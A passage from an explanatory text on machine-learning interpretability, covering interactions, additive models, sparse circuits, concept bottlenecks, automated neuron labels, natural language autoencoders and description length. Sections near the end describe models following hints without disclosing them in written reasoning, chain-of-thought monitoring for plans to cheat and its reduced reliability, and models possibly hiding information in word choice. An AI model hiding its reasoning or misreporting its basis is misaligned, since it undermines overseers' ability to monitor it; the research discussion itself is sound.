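Interactions matter because researchers often explain a model with graphs of its average effects. For the four flats, such a graph would show that two more bedrooms add 50 dollars, which is wrong for both distances. Stronger interactions make these graphs less reliable, and the effect for an individual case can even go in the opposite direction from the average.

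The measures can help someone choose between models that predict equally well. On data about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a support vector machine (which predicts from similarity to training examples) and a random forest (which averages many decision trees) had the same error. Molnar and colleagues suggest preferring the support vector machine because its interaction strength was lower (0.12, compared with 0.30 for the random forest) and each of its main effects was close to a straight line.

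Reducing interactions can also make a model less accurate. In a search for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10, the most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 points and an interaction strength of 0.64. Among the models with an interaction strength of at most 0.2, the most accurate had an error of 0.52. The most accurate model with straight-line main effects had no interactions and an error of 0.58.

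Graphs of single effects are more trustworthy when a model's interaction strength is low, but people may still be able to read a model whose interaction strength is high. On data about superconductors, a decision tree with at most two questions per path and three inputs in total had an interaction strength of 0.22, while a random forest that used all 81 inputs had 0.25. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't account for a model's structure, including whether it can be written as a short tree, and that interaction strength does not distinguish two-way interactions from higher-order ones.

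### A curve for each variable

A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps the constant and the main effects and leaves out everything else:

*f*(*x*) = *α* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Each *f* can be a curve of almost any shape. Hastie and Tibshirani invented these models in the 1980s, according to Räz. A common way to fit one is to start with rough guesses for all the curves, adjust each in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeat until the curves stop changing.

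Linear models are additive too, but a GAM can show, for instance, that distance hardly matters within three kilometres of the centre and lowers the price sharply after that. Räz describes two steps in understanding such a model. The reader first sees from the formula that each variable contributes separately, and can then study the graph for each variable on its own.

If bedrooms and distance may interact, a modeller can add a piece *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) for that pair and draw it as a map, with colours for the size of the effect. Adding three chosen pairs to a model of ten variables gives 13 pictures, and adding all 45 pairs gives 55. The pictures are also harder to use when a variable appears in more than one, because the reader has to combine the map with both curves to find the effect of a bedroom. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*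 (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) lists interactions among the things that can make GAMs difficult to interpret.

Räz compares GAMs with multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, which can include interactions from the start. MARS builds a model from bent lines such as max(0, *d* − 3), which the price network also computes. It can also multiply them. For example, the term max(0, *b* − 1) × max(0, 4 − *d*) would make extra bedrooms matter only within four kilometres. The method first adds the terms that reduce the error most, then removes those that contribute least. Grouping the remaining terms by the variables they contain gives a functional decomposition, showing which variables act alone and which act together.

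A GAM has no interactions but can have complicated curves, while MARS allows some interactions but builds them from simple pieces. MARS also leaves out variables that do not help, whereas the standard automatic procedure for GAMs keeps them all. Räz finds no theoretical reason to prefer one kind of simplicity to the other. The choice is explicit in MARS, because the score used to select terms penalises both the number of variables and the number of bends. How to balance the two is a practical matter.

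A readable effect can expose a problem that accuracy tests miss. The standard example is a model that predicts which patients with pneumonia are likely to die, so that a hospital can treat low-risk patients at home. Suppose the model is trained on records from a hospital that sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they do so well that they die less often than other patients. The model will then predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. This is accurate for patients who get the same care, so a test on the hospital's records will not reveal a problem. But a hospital that followed the model might send these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

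In an additive model, asthma has its own graph. A doctor can look at it, see that the effect is no reason to send someone home, and remove it. If asthma interacted with many other variables, the effect might be large for some patients and absent for others, and no single graph would show it. The doctor needs medical knowledge to spot the problem, because the graph correctly shows what the model does. Zapata Gonzalez warns that interpretable models show the correlations they use to predict, which people should not mistake for causes. The doctor also has to look at the right graph, and people who saw the weights of the New York apartment model were worse at correcting its mistakes than people who did not.

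### Different curves with the same predictions

When inputs are correlated, different sets of curves may give an additive model the same predictions. For instance, if every property is as far from the cathedral as from the town hall, a model could show prices rising by $10 per kilometre from the cathedral and falling by $15 per kilometre from the town hall. Its predictions would be the same as if prices fell by $5 per kilometre from either building alone, but a reader might conclude that guests pay to avoid the cathedral.

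Curves allow even more freedom than weights, because one can add a curve of any shape to one graph and subtract it from the other. Most fitting methods favour smooth curves, which narrows the choice, but the data may still give little reason to trust one set of graphs over another. Correlation could also undermine the doctor's repair. If the pneumonia model includes inhaler prescriptions, removing asthma and refitting the model could shift much of asthma's effect to the prescriptions.

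Correlated inputs also make a finished model harder to decompose reliably. Averaging the model's predicted prices over every combination of bedrooms and distance may include five-bedroom flats in the centre, even if the data contain none and the model has to extrapolate. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that this can bias the results of functional ANOVA, a widely used decomposition, and describes a generalised version that accounts for dependence between inputs.

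Correlation is also easy to mistake for interaction. In the shop that weighs fruit in bowls, the weight of the empty bowl is useful only in combination with the other reading, because the two are correlated, but the model *x*₁ − *x*₂ has no interactions. A switch is also useful for predicting parity only in combination with the others, but this is because they interact. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that measures of predictive power mix these two cases, and proposes a way to separate them.

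### Modules

A system with many interactions can still be manageable if they stay within groups. A system is modular if its parts form groups whose members interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its groups are weak but not absent. Over a short period, each group in such a system behaves almost as if it were alone, while over a longer period the groups affect each other mainly through a few overall quantities.

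For example, a company with 100 employees has 4,950 pairs of people who might affect each other's work. If it has ten departments of ten people, and each department deals with the others only through its budget, there are 450 pairs within departments and 45 pairs of departments. That is a tenth as many relationships to understand, and an outsider can study one department at a time.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives a similar small example, a classifier that takes 64 features and chooses among two animals and two colours. Treating the classifier as one dense map gives a complexity score of 2,096. Splitting it into separate pathways for animals and colours lowers the score to 1,744.

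A system can have few parts active at once without being modular. Suppose two successive layers of a network have 1,000 units each, and any input activates 20 units in each layer. Then at most 400 connections between active units matter for that input. But other inputs activate other units, and the layers have a million connections in total. Someone who understands how a unit behaves on one input may know little about how it behaves on another, because any of the 1,000 units in the previous layer can affect it. If each unit in the second layer had only ten incoming connections, there would be 10,000 in total, and a reader could list everything that directly affects a given unit.

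### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained Transformer language models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually lowered the number allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations, but only to about one in four.

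They deliberately left one component dense, a table that adjusts the prediction according to the most recent token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which. The table contains many numbers, but its meaning is easy to state.

To measure how tangled the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task. A circuit's nodes are neurons or the channels that carry information between parts of the network, and its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. An algorithm learns which nodes to keep and freezes the others at their average activations, so that they no longer respond to the input. The circuit has to get the loss on the task down to 0.15, roughly the loss of a model that always gives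 the right answer a probability of 86 per cent.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were about equally good at predicting Python code in general. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given loss on the tasks. Disabling only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, although the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

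### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that starts with a single quotation mark has to end with one, and likewise for double quotation marks. One of the sparse models chooses the closing mark as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
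2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and skip everything in between.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text.
4. If the copied signal is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Only 41 edges, including those nine, connect its main components to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

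A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among ten tokens but 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it fail by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

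### What the circuits measure

Gao and colleagues use the average number of edges in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability. Their finding that sparser weights make a model more interpretable therefore shows only that its circuits have fewer edges. Part of this reduction may come from the training method itself, which limits the number of connections. Ten nodes that each receive signals from ten others have 100 edges, but the same nodes have 20 if training allows each only two incoming connections.

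The researchers call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they studied three circuits by hand to check it. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Nobody tested whether other people could understand them. The best evidence that the researchers had understood something is their successful prediction about long lists, because they had not used those inputs to find the circuit.

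The bracket circuit was also much harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. 283 edges connect its six main channels to the rest of the network, and smaller components that the researchers left out of their account add another 1,217. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

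Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The extra computation is one reason to question whether researchers should impose sparsity during training.

Using sparse models to explain existing dense models would take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict a single mark after a double one. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

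*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined weights one by one. It starts from the problem that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It tests a weight-sparse model of code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia with 70 million parameters. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. A zero gives some information, because it rules out a direct connection between two nodes. But explaining weights separately does not explain how they work together, and a reader of the bracket circuit would still have to combine up to 1,500 edges.

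## Parts that have names in ordinary language

Gao and colleagues could explain how their sparse network closes a string partly because its neurons responded to things that already had names, such as an opening quotation mark. If the 12 nodes in the circuit had responded to mixtures that no phrase describes, the circuit would have been just as small but much harder to understand.

Natural-language grounding is a reliable match between the parts of a system and words that a reader already understands. The label "Monday" is unreliable for a neuron that is also active for mentions of Tuesday, or inactive for some mentions of Monday. Even a neuron that is active for every mention of Monday and nothing else may have no effect on what the network writes about Mondays, in which case the label describes when the neuron is active but not what it does.

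The other heuristics concern the system and the language used to describe it, while grounding also depends on who is reading. A hospital database with 5,000 yes-or-no fields, each labeled in English with a diagnosis, is well grounded for a doctor who reads English but poorly grounded for one who reads only Portuguese. A tiny system can lack grounding for everyone, as the formula 3*u* − 2*v* does if nobody knows what *u* and *v* measure. Calling *u* "distance" helps only if *u* is a distance, since a program runs the same way whatever its variables are called.

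### What a short word can hide

The rule "do not operate on frail patients" has a single condition, which makes it about as simple as a rule can be by most measures, but applying it takes judgment. Doctors assess frailty from weight loss, weakness, walking speed and much else, and may disagree about a particular patient. The rule can be short because its readers already know how to judge frailty. For someone programming a computer to apply the rule, nearly all the difficulty would be in specifying how to make that judgment.

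A short phrase can also predict behaviour well without explaining it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the AI alignment researcher describes how *E. coli* finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Anyone told that the bacteria "look for sugar" can predict that they will gather around a sugar cube, although each cell has about 4,400 genes. Wentworth complains that biologists have no way to get from their equations for the cell to words like "goal".

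### Models with named concepts in the middle

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose intermediate values are named concepts. One network, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as an x-ray, and predicts a list of concepts that people chose in advance. A second network, *f*, predicts the answer from those predictions alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

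One of Koh and colleagues' models graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that variable and get a new prediction. She can also ask what the model would have predicted if it had found no bone spur. They emphasise that this shows how the prediction depends on the model's estimate of the variable, not what would happen if a surgeon removed the spur.

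The model with named parts was about as accurate as an ordinary network on the x-rays. Its typical error was 0.418 grades when *f* and *g* were trained together, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. For photographs of 200 bird species, the named parts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Training *f* and *g* separately raised the error to about 24 per cent.

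These models are grounded but not simple in most other ways. In the bird model, *f* is linear, but connecting 112 attributes to 200 species takes 22,400 weights. The other part, *g*, is a large image network, and the attribute names don't explain how it classifies a wing as black.

The names may not even describe what *g* detects. The original bird labels contained errors, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. "Black wings" therefore came to mean "belongs to a species whose members mostly have black wings". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, to such models. For "wing pattern" the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg colour"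 none highlighted the leg. Labels shared by a whole species could produce this result, since a network that recognises the species can predict every label correctly without using the wing or the leg.

### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Guesses based on those values could be no better than chance, but a network that used the model's scores for the two concepts was right 69 per cent of the time.

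The researchers had trained the concept part first, without information about which digits were odd or even, so it had not learned to encode the answer in its scores. The leak occurred because the scores were continuous rather than yes-or-no. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a higher score for "is a 4" even if both scores are close to zero. Together, the two scores preserved much of the information about how the digits varied in shape, and the second network used it. A reader who saw that "is a 4" helped to predict the answer might wrongly conclude that the model had found some 4s.

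Leakage can be worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, three numbers were each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The third number decides the answer when exactly one of the first two is positive, so a model with named concepts for only the first two should have to guess in half the cases. The true values of those two concepts gave a 0.875 chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, but the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Its scores for the two named concepts also carried information about the third number.

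Replacing the graded scores with yes-or-no values prevents leakage in some cases but not all. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to graded scores, and in the digit example accurate yes-or-no values would stop it, since both would always be "no". However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about the data. Adding unnamed units to hold the missing information didn't reliably stop the named scores from leaking. Making the concepts uncorrelated also failed, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

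A formal definition compares the true concept *C* with the model's representation of it, *Ĉ*. Leakage about the answer *Y* occurs when

I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity gives about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns this comparison into a score, and defines another for information that one concept carries about the others. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that identified someone as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It was right about the person, and for a reader who checked only its answers there was nothing to notice.

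*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless the missing information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that people can still correct a leaky model's concepts effectively if its training includes cases where all the concepts have been corrected. He regards gaps in the explanation as a problem for leaky and non-leaky models alike, since no incomplete list can fully explain the answer.

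This last point conflates explaining why an animal is a reptile with explaining why a model predicts that it is one. If a non-leaky model lacks the concept of scales, its concepts can't explain why the animal is a reptile, but they do completely determine the model's prediction, unlike the concepts in a leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga's position is reasonable for someone who mainly wants accurate predictions that experts can correct, but less so for an auditor who needs to know what a decision depended on.

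Some newer models replace the fixed list with ordinary text. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that writes a caption for an image and then classifies the image from the caption. When the researchers added one concept typical of the correct class to each caption, accuracy on the 20 most often misclassified classes rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset. This shows that the classifier responds to the words, but it is weaker evidence that users could correct it, because choosing the added concept required knowing the correct class.

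### Labels written by language models

People have to choose a bottleneck's concepts before training. In a network that is already trained, researchers have to find names for the neurons, and there are too many to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this work with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of the neuron. Then it used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of other texts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

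In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reported scores for GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of these neurons "not very interesting".

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and nothing else. On average, the neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the examples their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50 per cent of the examples on which the neurons were active. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond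 to "Thursday" in one sentence.

The original score missed such errors because it tested each neuron on ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts will reveal the mistake is about 0.5 per cent. Among the 300 neurons, higher original scores were not associated with better results on the new test.

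Part of the gap arises because Huang and colleagues used a stricter standard. They counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron that is strongly active on the names of days and faintly active on many other words would pass the Bills test but fail the Huang test. But readers can't tell from the label "days of the week" that it covers only the strongest activations.

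Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected what the network did. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Descriptions did better than random choice for numbers, but still much worse than picking the neurons whose activations best matched the concept. No single neuron changed the network's behaviour in the expected way.

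Ordinary language is part of the problem because it can be vague. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether lasagne counts. Similarly, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. In conversation, a listener could ask what was meant. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, and accept that people would need training to read a more precise subset of English. Either change would lose some of the advantage of using words that readers already know.

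### How good are the newer scores?

Later researchers have mostly applied automatic labels to the latents of sparse autoencoders, and have made the labels cheaper to score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a system called Delphi cut the cost by a factor of about 150 by using open models and an easier test, in which a judge only has to pick out the texts that should activate the latent. *DLM-Scope* (2026) similarly has a language model write a label from texts that strongly activate the latent, then use the label to pick out the active texts from a mixture of active and inactive ones.

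An easier test can also be easier to pass without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored tests in which some words in each text are marked and the judge must decide whether the marks fit the label. The active examples were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the mark was on the ninth token. In one such test, answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, regardless of the label, was correct on almost every item.

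The paper therefore proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label. It also reports a test on texts cut at random points, where the strongest activation could be anywhere. In that test, an open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So the labels did contain some information, but a high score on the stored tests was not good evidence of it.

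Another check is to compare labels from several language models. *DECODE* (2026) collected labels from three language models for each of 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 9B and gave every label three different scores. If one model labels a latent "legal terms" and another labels it "Latin phrases", a researcher has reason to look more closely. Agreement is less informative, because language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

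These scores still mostly concern what activates a latent. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might cause the network to capitalise the next word or might help it count sentences. The label "full stops" fits both cases. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore scores a label on both what activates the latent and how the latent affects the output. To test the effect on output, the researchers turn up the latent and, separately, each of two random latents, then ask a judge which of the three resulting texts matches the label. A label that passes both tests has more support than one that passes only one, though the judge can pick the right text a third of the time by guessing.

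### Turning activations into text

Labelling one latent at a time leaves the reader to combine the labels. Some methods instead translate a whole list of activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one that works like a sparse autoencoder with text in place of latents. One language model turns the activations into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), both start as copies of the network under study, and training minimises the average of

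‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the real list of activations and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve along with the reconstruction. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that the descriptions also make false claims about the text the network was reading, and that these do not become less frequent with further training. A false detail may have little effect on the reconstruction. If the text is about a lawyer in Chicago, a description that mentions a lawyer in Boston could still produce nearly the right activations.

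The formula doesn't require the words to have their normal meanings. In principle, information could leak through a bottleneck made of sentences, because the two models could come to use the choice between synonyms, or the order of the sentences, to pass on something a human reader would miss.

People can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but claims about the network's computation are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, because a network processing a baking recipe might be computing something about dogs. This is a cautious use of "false", but it shows that plausibility is weak evidence of whether a description is true.

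Despite their false details, the descriptions can reveal information about a text that the model does not report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by asking Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing in English, with 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the original text.

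Researchers can also ask specific questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains other language models to answer such questions, for example whether the text being read is about politics. A wrong answer looks just like a right one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers are plain sentences with no sign of how certain they are. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle can fail to report a concept even when the activations contain it. A "no" from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, for much the same reason that an inactive latent is.

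### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) addresses how much of a network's activity corresponds to words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. Roughly, if strengthening a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some later point, the lens labels that pattern "spider". An older tool, the logit lens, shows only which token the model would write next.

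The J-space is the set of patterns that the lens finds. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of the model's middle layers. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of the human brain in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brain adjusts their posture.

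If the comparison holds, words are unusually well suited to explaining the part of a language model involved in reasoning that the model can report. But a tool that detects concepts by their effects on words will miss any concept that affects the output without making a particular word more likely. The J-space can therefore show where words describe the network well, but it doesn't cover everything the network represents.

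### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This applies the same heuristic to reasoning, because the steps are sentences instead of activations. A model multiplying 347 by 286 might write the partial products 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 and add them to get 99,242. Anyone who knows arithmetic can check each step and find the first mistake without looking inside the network. They still can't see how the network produced each line, since it performs a full computation for every token.

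The answer may not have come from the written steps. One way to test this is to change a step. If someone replaces 27,760 with 27,860 and the model now gives 99,342, it was using that line. If it still gives 99,242, it must have found the total in some other way. Researchers have also added a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C, and checked whether a model that switches to C mentions the hint. They found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

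A model's written words can also leave out information in its activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites two reports from 2026 that signals of uncertainty in a model's activations do not show up in the confidence it expresses in writing. A reader may therefore see a fluent, confident argument for an answer even when the model's activations indicate doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about such explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful.

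A chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring if it usually reveals the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. A model that plans a long series of steps may need to write some of them down, and a plan to cheat on a test would then be visible. But how well this works can vary between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning can remain good English while becoming less informative about what the model will do, so each new model needs its own test.

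### Concepts without words

Everything so far assumes that the right words exist. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that automatic methods for finding concepts work only for those that someone can state in ordinary language, which may leave out much of what matters in a specialised task.

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some reason for optimism. It holds that the structure of the world makes certain concepts natural to learn, so different learners, including people and neural networks, will tend to arrive at similar ones. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth distinguishes abstractions, which are about the structure of the world, from the internal organisation of a learner. Saying that training will make this organisation reflect those abstractions is a further, non-trivial claim.

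One argument for the hypothesis is that children learn words quickly. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 objects into those a word applies to and those it doesn't. If a child considered all of these equally likely meanings for "teddy bear", hearing whether the word applied to one object would reveal nothing about the others. But children usually need only a few examples, so they must already favour a small number of possible meanings, and they probably have the concept of a teddy bear before they learn the word.

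This shows that people share concepts, but not why. If they do so because teddy bears really do form a natural group, a neural network trained on data from the same world should learn that group too. But people may share the concept because human brains are alike, in which case a network may divide the world quite differently. People also have reasons to choose concepts that make communication easy, and these may not apply to a network trained only to predict.

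The evidence on networks is mixed. Koh and colleagues used linear probes to look for their named concepts in networks trained without those concepts. The probes got 9.3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottleneck models. The ordinary network may have held the same information in a form that a linear probe couldn't recover, but its activations were not neatly organized around the attributes birdwatchers use. The large share of latents that differ between training runs is also evidence against a single natural set of parts, although runs that divide the same space differently may still contain the same information.

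Lacking a word for something is less of an obstacle than lacking the concept. People had no word for the "carry" in addition until someone needed one, and now children learn it at school. Learning a new term takes effort, as the readers of the alien rules found, but a concept that people can learn will eventually get a name if it is useful enough. To test whether people can learn the concept behind an unnamed latent, one could show them texts on which it is active and texts on which it is not, then ask them to sort new ones. If they succeed, the latent needs only a name. If they keep failing after many examples, a new word will shorten the explanation but won't help anyone understand the latent.

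## Description length as a single measure of simplicity

Some researchers propose measuring linearity, discreteness, small size and nameability together by description length, the number of bits it takes to state something in a fixed language, because each can shorten an explanation. A linear model needs one number per input instead of a whole curve. A yes-or-no value takes one bit, while a decimal number may take 16. Fewer parts or interactions leave less to describe, and naming a latent shortens every later explanation that mentions it.

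Description length would answer Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about how to compare a model that uses few variables with one that uses few prototypes, because both counts can be converted into bits. It would also account for reuse, because it includes shared parts only once. If two circuits have 14 parts each and share 10, a reader has 18 parts to learn instead of 28.

### Measuring a sparse autoencoder in bits

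Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend by transmitting the autoencoder's dictionary once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. The description length is the total number of bits sent. Comparing description lengths is fair only between autoencoders that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

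Suppose each latent is either on or off. If one latent is active out of 2²⁰ (about a million), identifying it takes 20 bits. If three are active out of 1,024, there are about 178 million possible sets, so identifying the set takes about 27 bits. Here the larger dictionary gives a code that is both sparser and shorter.

Including the bits needed to describe the dictionaries reverses the ranking. If each latent's vector has 768 numbers of 8 bits each, the larger dictionary takes about 6.4 billion bits and the smaller one about 6.3 million. For a text of a million tokens, the totals are about 6.5 billion and 34 million bits. But the larger dictionary saves about seven bits per token, so after roughly 870 million tokens it gives the shorter total description again. As Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, the size of the dictionary is fixed, while the number of bits needed for the activations grows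 with the amount of data.

A computer can process that much text, but a person reads far less. She would look up only the latents she came across. With a million latents in the dictionary, almost every token could bring one she hadn't seen before, whereas with 1,024 she would soon see the same ones again.

For their own comparison, Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary and use the approximate upper limit

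*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*),

where *L*₀ is the number of active latents, *B* is the number of bits for each one's strength and *D* is the size of the dictionary. A published autoencoder for GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 latents active and 7 bits for each strength, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376.

They also consider an extremely sparse dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and calculate that it takes 13,993 bits per token. This figure seems to be wrong, because they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the autoencoder needs but less than the raw activations need. The autoencoder loses some information, as they acknowledge, while the other two methods lose none. The strongest objection to this dictionary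 is its size, which the formula counts only through the logarithm.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared ones that had the same reconstruction error. With many latents active, each latent represented a small fragment of a digit. With very few active, the latents looked like whole digits copied from the training images. The autoencoder with the shortest description fell between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimising the number of active latents would have led to the copied digits instead. The experiment supports measuring simplicity in bits rather than by sparsity, although the researchers judged the pictures themselves and did not test whether other people understood the strokes better.

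### Where bits and sparsity disagree

Large dictionaries tend to split general latents into more specific ones. Suppose a network represents two properties, A and B, and the autoencoder adds a third latent for inputs that have both. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always lowers the average number of active latents, but shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough.

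For example, suppose each of two properties holds for 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits per input, and adding a third for the combination raises this to 0.954. If both properties hold together for 8 per cent of inputs, the three latents take 0.685 bits. Description length therefore favours adding the third latent only in the second case.

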